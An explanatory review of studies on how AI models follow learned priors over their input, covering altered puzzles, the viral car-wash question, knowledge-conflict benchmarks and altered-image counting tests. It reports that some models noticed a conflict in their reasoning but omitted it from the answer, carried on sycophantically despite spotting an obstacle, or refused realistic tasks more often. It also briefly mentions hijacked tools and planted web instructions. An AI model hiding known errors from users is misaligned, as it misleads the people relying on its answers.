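| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
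| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models improved by 5 to 19 percentage points after the rewording. This improvement is stronger evidence than the drop from the originals, because the rewording removes the resemblance to the familiar question without changing the reasoning required.

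The size of the gain is less reliable. The people who wrote the unpuzzles were told to check that large models got them wrong, and to try again if the models got them right. The researchers kept each reworded version only if the model that wrote it then solved it correctly. Selecting failures for one set and successes for the other would produce some gap even if familiarity had no effect. This selection affects how many such cases end up in the collection, but it can't explain why a model answers 10 to the shortened locker puzzle.

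### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The question resembles many ordinary questions about short trips, for which walking is good advice. Like TrapQA's trailer scenario, it isn't an altered version of one famous puzzle.

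Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 of them the question that month. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 chose walking on the first try. When each model answered ten more times, only five chose driving every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten. Thirty-three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right.

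The models that chose walking usually gave sensible reasons for walking a short distance, such as saving fuel. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, and then chose walking. A right answer didn't always come from the right reason. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on its first try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes. It gave the same argument in the next ten runs and chose walking every time.

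Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have had the knowledge it needed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports a test with a distance of 100 metres, in which the model was wrong in all 20 trials when given only the question. When told to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time. However, the instruction might also have made it favour driving in general, and Jo did not test a case where walking was correct.

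Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models for the same weakness with 1,145 questions that contain a hidden obstacle and many numbers that encourage calculation. One type involves a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 55% of cases, and GPT-5.5 avoided it in 46%. Wu and colleagues had chosen questions that an AI model got wrong, so these figures don't show how often such errors occur in everyday use.

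Wu and colleagues also found that some models noticed the obstacle and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 86% of the cases where it recognised the problem. This looks more like sycophancy than a prior overriding the input. When the researchers asked about the obstacle without the surrounding task, the models could often supply the relevant common sense. But they ran this check only on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about cases where a model never mentioned it.

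### Does the answer depend on the distance?

If a model understands that the car has to be at the car wash, the distance shouldn't matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested this on seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from each model and calculated the log-odds of walking at each distance *d*:

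$$s(d)=\log\frac{P(\text{walk}\mid d)}{P(\text{drive}\mid d)}$$

A positive score means the model prefers walking. If the need for the car settles the matter, the car-wash score should be negative at every distance and the curve should be flat. If the need for the car is only one consideration among others, the curve should follow the one for the coffee shop, but lower down:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

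Here δ is a negative number that stays roughly the same at all distances. The second pattern fits all seven models. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average δ from −2.0 to −10.1. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. It matters more that the car-wash curve falls at all.

In Qwen3-32B, for example, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The scores use natural logarithms, so 4.9 still means odds of more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking. The model switched to driving at 5 km for the coffee shop and at 2 km for the car wash.

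Prior-driven bias can be described on the log-odds scale using the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. A short distance normally favors walking. The mention of a car wash should rule that out, because nobody can wash a car that is still at home, but it lowers the log-odds of walking by only a limited amount. That isn't enough when the model's usual preference for walking is strong.

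Of the seven models, only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance. Its curve fell with distance like the others', but its preference for walking was so weak (0.9 for a coffee shop 10 metres away) that a small shift was enough to reverse it. In Wunderlich's test, the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs, so its success seems to depend on how the question is asked. Li and colleagues measured the models' answers before any written reasoning, so the curves might look different if the models reasoned first.

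### Noticing the constraint or playing safe

For a broader test, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday questions. Most of them combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with an unstated requirement. Fourteen models averaged 84% on the 142 basic questions where the requirement applied. They did worst, at 62%, on questions where something had to be brought to the destination, such as a car to a car wash. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.4 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60%. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, average accuracy also rose from 70% to 84% as the cue became weaker.

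A model could do well on these questions by always picking the more cautious option. To rule this out, Li and colleagues wrote 100 more scenarios, each in two versions that differ by only a few words. One pair replaces a couch with a lamp, so there is no longer anything heavy to carry. They tested ten models on these pairs in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but it acted as if the requirement applied in 18% of the cases where it did not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 92% and 31%.

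The people who checked the scenarios made the second mistake about 10% of the time. This figure understates their error rate, because Li and colleagues used their answers to decide which scenarios to keep. Overall, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the checkers, and the other nine models did worse.

The car-wash type was still the hardest for most models. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 47% of those cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. Models trained since February 2026 may have learned the answer to the viral question itself, so a model that answers "drive" could also be repeating a memorized answer. Only a paired question, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, would show whether it is.

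### Do people make the same mistake?

Many people also get the car-wash question wrong. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, asked 10,000 people the question for Wunderlich's test, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better over their ten runs. So the question is harder than it looks, at least for people choosing quickly between two options. Those who chose walking may have relied on the same rule of thumb as the models.

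On riddles, though, people and models tend to err in opposite directions. For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues removed the trick from each of 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the only explanation needed is that Monday follows Sunday.

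Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 85% on the real riddles and 51% on the altered ones. The 100 people in the study scored 51% on the real riddles and 81% on the altered ones. In 91% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. None of the models used extended reasoning, which might have helped.

This comparison is not quite fair to the models. Many of the riddles were probably in their training data, whereas the researchers excluded people's answers to riddles those people already knew. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people would do on altered versions of familiar riddles.

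However, the models' results show that familiarity matters. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The more accurately a model could do this, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.43 for the real riddle and by 0.76 for the altered one. Like the rewording test, this links the errors to familiarity, but it doesn't depend on choosing questions that models had failed.

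### Are the altered questions fair?

Some apparent failures come from ambiguous questions. In 2024, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, a test based on primary-school maths problems. In one part, they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't supposed to change the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 95% to 63%. This task differs from the altered puzzles because the model has to ignore an addition rather than notice a change. Still, people have often cited the result as proof that models only match patterns.

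A rerun in March 2026 tested the same version of GPT-4o along with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the problems with the extra clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. At first the results matched the original finding, but GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those 117, accuracy fell by at most about two percentage points, which could have been due to chance. One of the rejected clauses said that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which most people would take into account when adding up the score.

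The filter may have been too strict. A second AI model classified 36% of the same clauses as irrelevant, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. Clauses that a model classifies as clearly irrelevant are probably also the least likely to mislead a model, so the filter may also have removed some fair but difficult questions.

Altered puzzles can also be ambiguous. A model might reasonably take "opposite directions" in the two-car question for a typo, because people who ask when two cars will meet usually mean cars that approach each other. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the questions contained no mistakes and should be read literally. Scores on the altered questions rose by only about 5 percentage points on average, although o1 improved from 30% to 41%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they had not intended, and Fascendini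 and colleagues accepted alternative answers that made sense.

Fascendini and colleagues also consider the objection that looking for a trick is rational, because almost every text that looks like a riddle has one. That justifies expecting a trick before reading the details, but not inventing one when the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, which needs no trick to explain it.

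These objections mostly make the error rates less reliable. Several of the collections overrepresent questions that models had failed, some questions are open to interpretation, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. But ambiguity can't explain why o1 chose the bank teller, or why models did worse on the altered versions of riddles they could recite. The evidence still supports the claim that familiar wording can make a model miss a decisive change, though it doesn't show that models can only recite. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each reproduce 43% of the original riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Claude solved 35%.

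## What happens when a document contradicts what the model learned?

When a document conflicts with a model's prior, researchers can test which one the model follows. They first ask a question without the document, which gives the input-removed baseline. They then change the relevant fact in the document, add the altered text to the prompt and ask again. A model that repeats its first answer is following its prior, while one that gives the altered fact is following the document.

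Many AI products depend on how models handle these conflicts. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can use facts that were missing from its training data or have changed since. The search is pointless if the model answers from its prior anyway, but a model that always follows the documents will repeat their mistakes.

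### Early experiments

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) edited a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, not Germany, in 1917. When they asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. They then measured how often models gave the original answer, counting only cases where they gave either the original or the substitute. On questions from the training data, the original answer's share rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

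Models also ignored the altered passage more often if the passages they were trained on had been less relevant to the questions. Such a model has learned that passages often don't contain the answer, which was true in training but becomes a bias when the passage does contain it.

Swapping a single name in a passage can leave other clues to the true answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage that names London as the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered Washington. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write new passages supporting false answers, and models mostly accepted these. With two such passages in the prompt, GPT-4 chose its own answer over the passages' answer in only 9% of cases. When the researchers added one passage that supported GPT-4's answer, the figure rose to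 50%.

Xie and colleagues call this preference for the learned answer confirmation bias, but some of it follows from Bayes' rule. A passage that supports the learned answer offsets some of the evidence from passages that contradict it, so the prior has more influence on the result.

### Altering a document by degrees

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou tested how the size of an error affects the outcome, using six models from 2024 and about 1,300 questions. The questions covered drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, and years, names and places from Wikipedia. The researchers multiplied most numerical answers by factors between 0.1 and 10 and moved years by up to a century in either direction. They altered names and places at three levels. "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene" at the first level, "Bilgorn Grevalle" at the second and "Blob Lawnface" at the third.

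The table shows how the models responded when either their first answer or the document was right, but not both. The remaining responses matched neither.

| Model | Model right: kept its answer | Model right: adopted the document's error | Document right: adopted its answer | Document right: kept own error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% | 5% |
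| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% | 6% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% | 4% |

Prior override was therefore rare in this test, and the opposite error was common. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one in 61% of cases.

However, the last column probably understates the effect of a strong prior. When a model gets a question wrong without the document, its answer is often only a weak guess. GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without the article, and its answers to these questions had an average probability of 47%, compared with 82% for drug doses. The five-legged dog is a harder test because the model has a strong prior for an answer that is wrong for that picture.

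Token probabilities were available for three of the models, and the researchers used them to measure each model's confidence in its first answer. When confidence was 10 percentage points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer. Bayes' rule predicts this direction, but the effect is modest, since even going from no confidence to complete confidence would lower the chance by only 10 to 45 points.

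Models also adopted the document's answer less often the further it was from their own. This makes sense, since a dose ten times the usual maximum is more likely to be a misprint than one that is 20% higher. But it means that models are worst at rejecting small errors, which users are least likely to notice. Claude Opus adopted false answers 30% less often than GPT-4o when the alterations were the same size.

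Adding four more documents on similar subjects made GPT-4o keep its correct answer more often (54% of the time, up from 36% in the matching run with one document). The extra documents also reduced accuracy when the models were given a correct document, slightly for GPT-4o (from 94% to 92%) and more for Claude Opus (from 94% to 84%).

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, and used the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. The model adopted about two thirds fewer false answers from documents, but kept its own wrong answers about four times as often. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the documents are wrong. The test contained far more false documents than a normal search would return, which favours any method that relies less on documents.

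### Newer models

More recent models still adopt false claims from documents when the claims are plausible. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on advanced questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without help. For each question, an AI model wrote a document arguing for the most believable wrong answer.

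In a multiple-choice test with these documents, the models usually chose the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their original answers most often. All five models resisted the documents' answers more often on FaithEval, an older test whose documents contradict common sense. This agrees with the ClashEval result on large alterations.

Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models also flagged them least often. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, noted the conflict in their written reasoning much more often than in the answer a user would see. So in some cases the model evidently detected the conflict but left it out of its answer.

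Luo and colleagues then put the same false claims into realistic requests, ranging from low-stakes tasks, such as updating personal notes, to higher-stakes ones, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models usually did the task. GPT-5.4 tended to do it and correct the error, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, particularly when the stakes were high. The other three models were about as willing to do high-stakes tasks as low-stakes ones.

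Models flagged the conflict almost every time when the documents were least plausible, but only about 25% of the time when they were most plausible. The models, not subject experts, rated the plausibility. A document that a model rates as plausible may be one that contradicts a weakly held belief, so this result may be further evidence of the effect of confidence.

### Tool results and the present date

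Search engines, databases and other tools return their results as text in the model's prompt, so a wrong result can mislead a model just as a wrong document can. Xie and colleagues designed their passages partly to stand in for tool output, and they warn that a hijacked tool could easily deceive a model.

A tool can also return a correct result that contradicts the training data because the world has changed. ClashEval tests part of this problem with news questions drawn from Associated Press articles published in March 2024. The six models answered only 6 to 11% of these questions correctly without the article, and 91 to 97% with the unaltered article. But many of the questions were about details such as a basketball player's score in one match, so the models had no strong prior to overcome. It should be harder for a model to accept a new fact when it learned an older one thoroughly, such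 as the name of a long-serving head of government.

The present date is a similar case. A model's training data ends at some point, so the model will tend to expect a date from before then, although people may use it for years afterwards. If a search result carries a later date, the model could mistake a true report for a misprint or fiction. This would be a prior from the wrong setting, since the dates in training data show when people wrote the text, not when someone will use the model. Neither ClashEval nor the test by Luo and colleagues varied the present date, so they don't show how common this mistake is.

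### Unusual business processes

Models can also revert to the usual version of a process when a document describes a whole sequence of steps. Kourani and colleagues asked ten models from 2024 and 2025 to turn descriptions of business processes into formal diagrams. The four processes included a sales order and the handling of a complaint. The researchers made reversed versions and shuffled versions, which kept the structure of the process but swapped the steps around. The models received either a written description or an event log, which records the order in which the steps took place.

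The researchers compared each result with the standard, reversed and shuffled processes. They counted a hallucination when a model received an altered process but its result was closest to the standard one. This happened in 27 of 80 attempts with written descriptions and 20 of 80 with event logs. Logs leave less room for interpretation, which may be why models followed them more often.

Some of these cases may be poor work rather than prior override, because a result can be closest to the standard process without resembling it much. Other cases are much clearer. Five of the ten models, when given a log of the reversed sales order, produced a diagram that matched the standard process completely, even though nothing in the log supports that order of steps.

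The shuffled versions also show that complexity isn't the main problem, because they have the same structure as the originals. With written descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.80 on the standard processes but only 0.11 on the shuffled ones. The smaller OpenAI model o4-mini averaged 0.53 and 0.50. Of the ten models, Gemini scored highest on the standard descriptions and among the lowest on the shuffled ones.

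Telling the models to ignore background knowledge and rely only on the input halved the number of hallucinations, to 13 for descriptions and 10 for logs. The effect varied a lot between models. On reversed logs, o3's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.79, while Grok 3's fell slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro still turned the reversed sales order into the standard one.

These results seem to conflict with ClashEval, where models rarely kept a wrong answer. One likely reason is that models resist implausible documents, and a sales order that starts with the confirmation is about as implausible as "Blob Lawnface". This resistance protected the user from an error in ClashEval, but it caused one here because the user wanted a diagram of the process in the document.

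### Rules drawn from examples

The input can also be a set of labelled examples from which the model must infer a general rule. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) gave models examples from two groups, such as genuine and fake hotel reviews, and asked for rules that tell the groups apart. The other tasks involved jokes, hostile comments, chest X-rays and questions about images. The researchers scored each rule by how accurately a model could sort new cases with it.

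Removing the examples made almost no difference. In the simplest version of the test, GPT-4o's best rules averaged 68.6% accuracy both with 30 examples and with none. Swapping the two labels on every example lowered this only to 65.2%, or to 67.5% when the researchers laid out the examples differently. If the model had fully followed the swapped labels, its rules would have been reversed and its accuracy would have dropped below 50%. Hotel reviews were a partial exception, since swapping their labels changed nearly half of the predictions when the model used several rules together.

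It is less clear that the models relied too much on their priors. When the labels were correct, ignoring the examples did not hurt their performance. The patterns may also be too subtle to find in 30 examples, in which case removing or relabelling the examples would make no difference, however much weight the models gave them.

In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the model six texts presented as examples of positive sentiment, up to five of which were actually negative, and asked for a rule and the examples that supported it. The model consistently left out the negative texts, even when they made up five of the six. It had clearly processed the negative texts but excluded them. A person trying to work out what makes a text positive might well do the same, assuming those examples were mislabelled.

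The result matters most when researchers use a model to discover something new in their data. A rule that the model presents as a finding may only be common knowledge from its training. Researchers can easily check by asking the model for rules without giving it the data and seeing whether the same rule appears.

### What the document says and what is true

Models that always trusted the document would have avoided the errors on business processes, but they would have done worse on ClashEval, because they would have repeated every false dose to the user. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the system had retrieved satirical or mistaken web pages. A stronger prior would have helped there. Trusting every document would also make it easier for an attacker to plant false information or hidden instructions in a web page.

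How much a model should rely on a document over what it learned depends on whether the user wants to know what the document says or what is true. For example, a summary of a drug leaflet should include the leaflet's mistakes, but a model asked how much of the drug is safe should treat the leaflet as only one piece of evidence.

*Task Matters* tested whether models can switch between a document and their own knowledge when told explicitly which to use. In one example, a model's learned answer is that a boulder carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible passage attributes them to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. The researchers told the model to answer some questions only from the passage and others only from its own knowledge.

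GPT-5.2 had trouble both with using only the passage and with ignoring it. When it had to use only the passage, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower if the passage was implausible than if the passage agreed with the model's belief. When it had to ignore the passage, the correct answer was whatever it had believed beforehand, whether or not that was true. Its accuracy was 89% if the passage agreed with that belief, 72% if the passage was implausible, and only 34% if the passage was plausible but contradicted the belief. Copying a sentence from the passage was much easier for the model, and contradictions had little effect on how well it did so.

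So the same model relied too much on its prior in one task and too much on the document in the other. We would expect this from a model that always gives some weight to both, regardless of its instructions. Methods that always favour the document, including some that change how the model picks each token, therefore improve performance on the first task but reduce it on the second.

Users often don't say which kind of answer they want. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, a model that took the question to be about the document could reasonably choose the document's answer, but it would still have no good reason to leave out the conflict. A response that reports what the document says and adds that it appears to be wrong serves both kinds of user, but most responses in that test did not do this.

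Confusing the two questions also affects research, because many experiments use a language model to grade answers. In one case from *Task Matters*, a passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "yes". The tested model's answer matched this and repeated the passage's advice. The grader, GPT-4o, marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to check whether the answer matched the reference. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.90 among the human graders themselves.

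## Do models report what an image shows or what they expect?

A picture can contradict a model's prior more plainly than most documents can, because the model doesn't have to judge whether the source is reliable. Vo and colleagues built VLMBias, a large collection of such pictures, and published it at ICLR in 2026.

The realistic pictures show 91 animals with one extra leg, and cars and shoes with altered logos. Vo and colleagues made them with image generators, which can have the same bias. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. They used code to draw flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

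Earlier tests often included a particular answer in the question, as in "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", so the wording could have caused some of the errors. Vo and colleagues asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They called Nike's swooshes "stylized curves" to avoid naming the brand.

Five models from early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) all scored 100% on questions about 66 unaltered pictures, so they recognised the subjects and knew the usual answers. On the altered test pictures, their mean accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the usual answer.

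| Subject | Alteration | Correct | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2% | 94% |
| Logos | One element changed, such as an extra stripe | 6% | 93% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% | 89% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26% | 68% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% | 93% |
| Optical illusions | Half of the pictures changed to reverse the answer | 51% | 49% |
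| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% | 43% |

The averages slightly understate the problem because half of the illusions were unaltered, and the default answer was right for those. The models got only 24% of the altered illusions right. Leaving out the unaltered ones would lower the overall accuracy to about 13%.

Changing the question or enlarging the pictures didn't help much. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or a similar question, the models answered correctly for 25% of the altered pictures. Vo and colleagues also put the normal and altered versions of an animal side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" 12% of the time, far less than the 50% expected from guessing. Tripling the width of the pictures improved accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

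Vo and colleagues showed the pictures to 78 people for between 0.2 and 2 seconds and found that people did much better with more time. Those who had 0.2 seconds got half of the altered animals right and gave the default answer 34% of the time. With 2 seconds, they got 94% right and gave the default answer 5% of the time. Relying on the prior makes sense after a brief glimpse, but it is excessive when the whole picture is available.

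### Backgrounds and longer reasoning

Removing the backgrounds raised the models' mean accuracy by 21.09 percentage points, to 38.14%, and more than halved the share of default answers, to 35%. For the animals, this meant cropping the picture to the part with the legs. Vo and colleagues conclude that the surroundings help a model recognise the subject, and that recognising it triggers the default answer. Cropping also makes the legs fill more of the picture, but picture size had little effect, which suggests that this isn't the main reason for the improvement.

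As o3, o4-mini and xAI's Grok-4 used more reasoning tokens, their accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell. This is only a correlation, because nobody controlled how long the models reasoned. They may have written more about the questions they found hardest, which could explain the fall. Default answers became less common as the reasoning got longer, so the errors after long reasoning were more often other wrong counts. o3 wrote no reasoning on 36% of the questions.

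In the ChatGPT app, o4-mini could also run code to crop or enlarge a picture, and its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time. It used these tools on only 30% of the questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% of all questions. But the model chose when to use the tools, so they may not account for the whole difference.

### Expectations formed within the picture

The patterned grids have between 6 and 12 cells per side. The number of dots or tally marks in a cell increases from one at the edge to a maximum in the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. The question is how many marks that cell contains. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models can't have learned in training how many marks any cell usually has.

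The expectation must therefore come mostly from the rest of the picture, which is part of the input. When a model gives the number that fits the pattern, it is giving the rest of the picture more weight than the cell in question, although training may also have taught it that patterns usually continue. Or it may have read the wrong cell. Cells at the same distance from the edge contain the same number of marks, so reading a neighbouring cell would often give the same wrong answer.

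### Later models

Progress on these pictures has been uneven. Vo and colleagues also tested GPT-5, from August 2025, which scored 30.72% overall. It got 85% of the questions about chess pieces right but only 5% of those about animals. Grok-4, from July 2025, scored 17.71%.

*SABRE* (August 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3% on VLMBias, much higher than the earlier 17.05%. The new figure includes yes/no questions, so the two may not be directly comparable. But the early-2025 models got only about 25% of the yes/no questions on altered pictures right, so most of the improvement is probably real. VLMBias was still the hardest of the five existing collections in that comparison for Gemini, which scored between 70% and 90% on the other four.

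*Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) tested GPT-5 on a separate set of pictures. On counting questions, the model was right 93.2% of the time with the originals and 15.1% with the altered versions, where 84.5% of its answers followed the prior. Results for other subjects were more mixed. GPT-5 did better on altered industrial pictures (85%) than on the originals (73%). On medical pictures, it got 61% of the originals and 32% of the altered versions right. Since it also missed many of the originals, some of its errors on the altered versions probably came from difficulty reading medical images.

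### Bias or poor counting?

A model that counts badly could also say that a five-legged dog has four legs. VLMBias adds only one leg to each animal, so a model that misses one leg gives the same answer as a model that reports what it expects.

Some results do suggest that the models count poorly. Removing the backgrounds reduced the share of default answers by 41 percentage points but raised accuracy by only 21, so other wrong answers replaced about half of the lost default answers. In another experiment, Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini two correctly labelled example pictures and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its share of default answers fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. The same help raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%.

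A small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S, had trouble even with plain shapes, for which there is no usual number. It could tell four rectangles from five only about two thirds of the time. But Moondream-2B, a small model trained to mark the position of each item it counts, got the number of legs right for 74% of the animals, so the extra legs are clear enough for a model to count.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to separate the two explanations. It uses 554 pairs of pictures, each with a usual and an altered version, covering 379 subjects. Most of the counts are small, which models should find easiest. Many of the alterations change the count by more than one, as in a rabbit with four ears or a giraffe with five heads, so a default answer is less likely to be close to the correct one.

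The 16 models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Each question had four options, including the correct count and the usual one. The models chose the usual count in 77% of their errors, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would have given about 33%. When the models had to supply a number themselves, the share was about 74%. So most of the errors seem to come from the prior.

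Groups of 25 people, each seeing the picture for a few seconds, answered the same questions by majority vote. They were right on 98.9% of the usual pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. A majority vote is more accurate than a typical individual, but the result shows that the altered pictures were clear.

Newer models had the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, scored 96.9% on the usual pictures, the highest of any model, but 47.5% on the altered ones. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, also did worse on these than the best open models. Alzahrani and colleagues turned off written reasoning for these tests. Turning it on for four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

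The models' counting ability also affected their accuracy on altered pictures, which fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on the usual pictures didn't fall in this way, probably because a model can give the right number of legs for a spider without counting them. The prior therefore raises scores on the usual pictures as well as lowering them on the altered ones. As a result, the drop from 91.6% to 49.5% overstates how much more accurate the models would be on altered pictures if they had no prior and simply counted.

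Models gave the default answer more often when something was missing (64 to 67%) than when something had been added (22 to 36%). In ordinary photographs, a leg that isn't visible is usually hidden behind something, so answering "four" for a dog with three visible legs is often sensible. It was wrong here because Alzahrani and colleagues made sure the altered parts were in full view.

The bias also varied by subject. Models gave the usual count for 73% of altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of altered buildings. This fits the idea that stronger priors cause more errors, since the number of chimneys on a cottage varies more than the number of legs on an insect. But insect legs are also thin and numerous, so they are harder to count.

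Recognising the subject in an image seems to affect a model's answer more than reading the subject's name in the question. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, while blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points. In VLMBias, though, naming the subject in the question lowered the average accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini by about 5 percentage points, so words can reinforce an expectation that the image has already triggered.

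### Altered optical illusions

To find out how much of an error comes from familiarity, researchers need to compare a familiar picture with an equally difficult one that doesn't look familiar. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li et al., CVPR 2026) presents VI-Probe, a test with such pairs for 27 optical illusions.

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two circles of the same size look different because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A model that answers "equal" is correct, but it may only be repeating the well-known explanation. Sun and colleagues therefore made altered versions in which the two circles differ in size. They also made control pictures of both the original and the altered illusion without the surrounding circles.

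Each question came in two opposite forms, such as whether the circles are the same and whether they are different. A model got credit only if it answered both forms correctly. The table shows the results for five of the 15 models, all from 2025.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
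| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 21% | 92% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78% | 16% | 89% | 24% | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |

The last column compares the two drops in accuracy:

$$R=\frac{|\text{accuracy on original illusions}-\text{accuracy on altered illusions}|}{|\text{accuracy on original controls}-\text{accuracy on altered controls}|}$$

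GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87 percentage points on the illusions and by 44 on the controls, so *R* is about 2. About half of the drop on the illusions would therefore have happened without the familiar pattern, because GPT-5 often missed the difference even between two plain shapes. The other half more likely comes from recognising the illusion, although the surrounding shapes could also make the comparison harder.

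GPT-5 averaged only 4% across the ten sizes of difference that Sun and colleagues tested, so it must have missed most of the large differences as well as those too small for people to notice reliably.

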